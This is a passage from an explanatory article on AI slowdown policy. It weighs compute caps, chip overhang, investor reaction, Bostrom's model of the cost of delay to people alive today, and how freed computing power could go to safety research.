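Whether a pause is feasible depends partly on what people like Amodei support, and opinion moved quickly in 2026. The disagreement over whether a pause is desirable is about how much safety research remains to be done. If another year or two would make the risk very small, as Amodei hopes, a long pause would waste much of AI's benefit. If the problem needs many years, pacing domestic development only postpones the danger. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how long the research will take, but both sides support outside evaluators, mandatory testing and waiting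 periods. Larsen and Dean think the year their cap would provide is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to establish a more lasting policy.

### Accumulated chips

Some critics fear that a slowdown would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities once it ended. Factories would keep making chips during the slowdown, and companies could then use them all at once. Society would face rapid change without having had time to get used to the weaker systems in between.

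AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this would happen only if the limit ended suddenly and progress could largely catch up to where it would have been. The first condition is easy to meet under Larsen and Dean's cap, because the chips would already be running, mostly for customers, and a company could quickly move them back to research. Raising research's share of computing power from 15% to 64% would more than quadruple the company's research computing power, even without new chips. Catching up is harder because researchers would still have to do the experiments they had missed, though stored-up ideas and data would make this faster.

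Regulators can reduce the risk by raising the limit gradually. This works less well if the limit ends because an agreement collapses. The AI Futures Project worries about this most for international deals, which might last for years while unused capacity builds up. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both sides would lose their chips if the deal broke down.

### Investors

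Developers depend on investors who expect rapid growth, so a company's share price might fall if it slows down. Anthropic's shares instead rose by about 8% in early trading on 30 November, according to a Reuters report that Parekh relays. But Anthropic's measures would delay its progress by only days or weeks, and investors might react differently to a cap that delayed it by a year.

A cap would free computing power for serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share used for this rises from 19% to 51%, or about 2.7 times as much. If demand kept up, revenue could rise even as research slowed. Customers move quickly to newer models, so a company that capped itself voluntarily would lose business to rivals that kept releasing them. A cap on every developer would largely remove that problem, at least until foreign models caught up.

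### What delay costs people alive today

Delay could also lead to more deaths, because about 170,000 people die every day and advanced AI might find cures for most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

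(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom's results are more moderate when people can wait for AI to become safer. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI is 20%, a year's delay means that 2.5% of people die before a launch that had an 80% chance of success, a loss of about two percentage points. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the delay also lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, a gain of two points. The loss and the gain nearly cancel out, and the best delay in the model is about eight months. If research instead halves the risk each year, the first year gains ten points and the best delay is 2.6 years.

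Even counting only people alive today, a delay of a year or more can do more good than harm if safety improves quickly.

Bostrom favours a late pause, which would let researchers test a human-level system itself before its full release. In several scenarios, the best course in his model is even to speed up until such a system exists. This counts against a cap that starts in January 2027. The AI Futures Project answers that governments that plan to wait may never act. They might change their minds, or they might not agree that AI has reached the chosen point until it has passed more dangerous ones. Starting early would also give them practice. But Bostrom warns that if an early pause seems pointless afterwards, people may refuse a later one that would have done more good. He also fears that work could move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes.

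### Using the time

Slowing down achieves little if nobody uses the extra time. In Larsen and Dean's example, the cap frees 45% of a company's computing power, but about 32 percentage points of that go to customers and only seven to other research, including safety. That research would have nearly three times as much computing power as before, but it also needs researchers and good ideas. More businesses would also come to depend on AI, which could make later restrictions harder to impose.

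Requiring a minimum share for safety research would direct more of the freed capacity there. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at around 5% and raising the share to 25% once the publication rules work. The initial share is small enough that little would be lost if companies misused it. Institutions need the time too, but even a fairly quick federal law might need 30 months to take effect, and a one-year delay would cover less than half of that.
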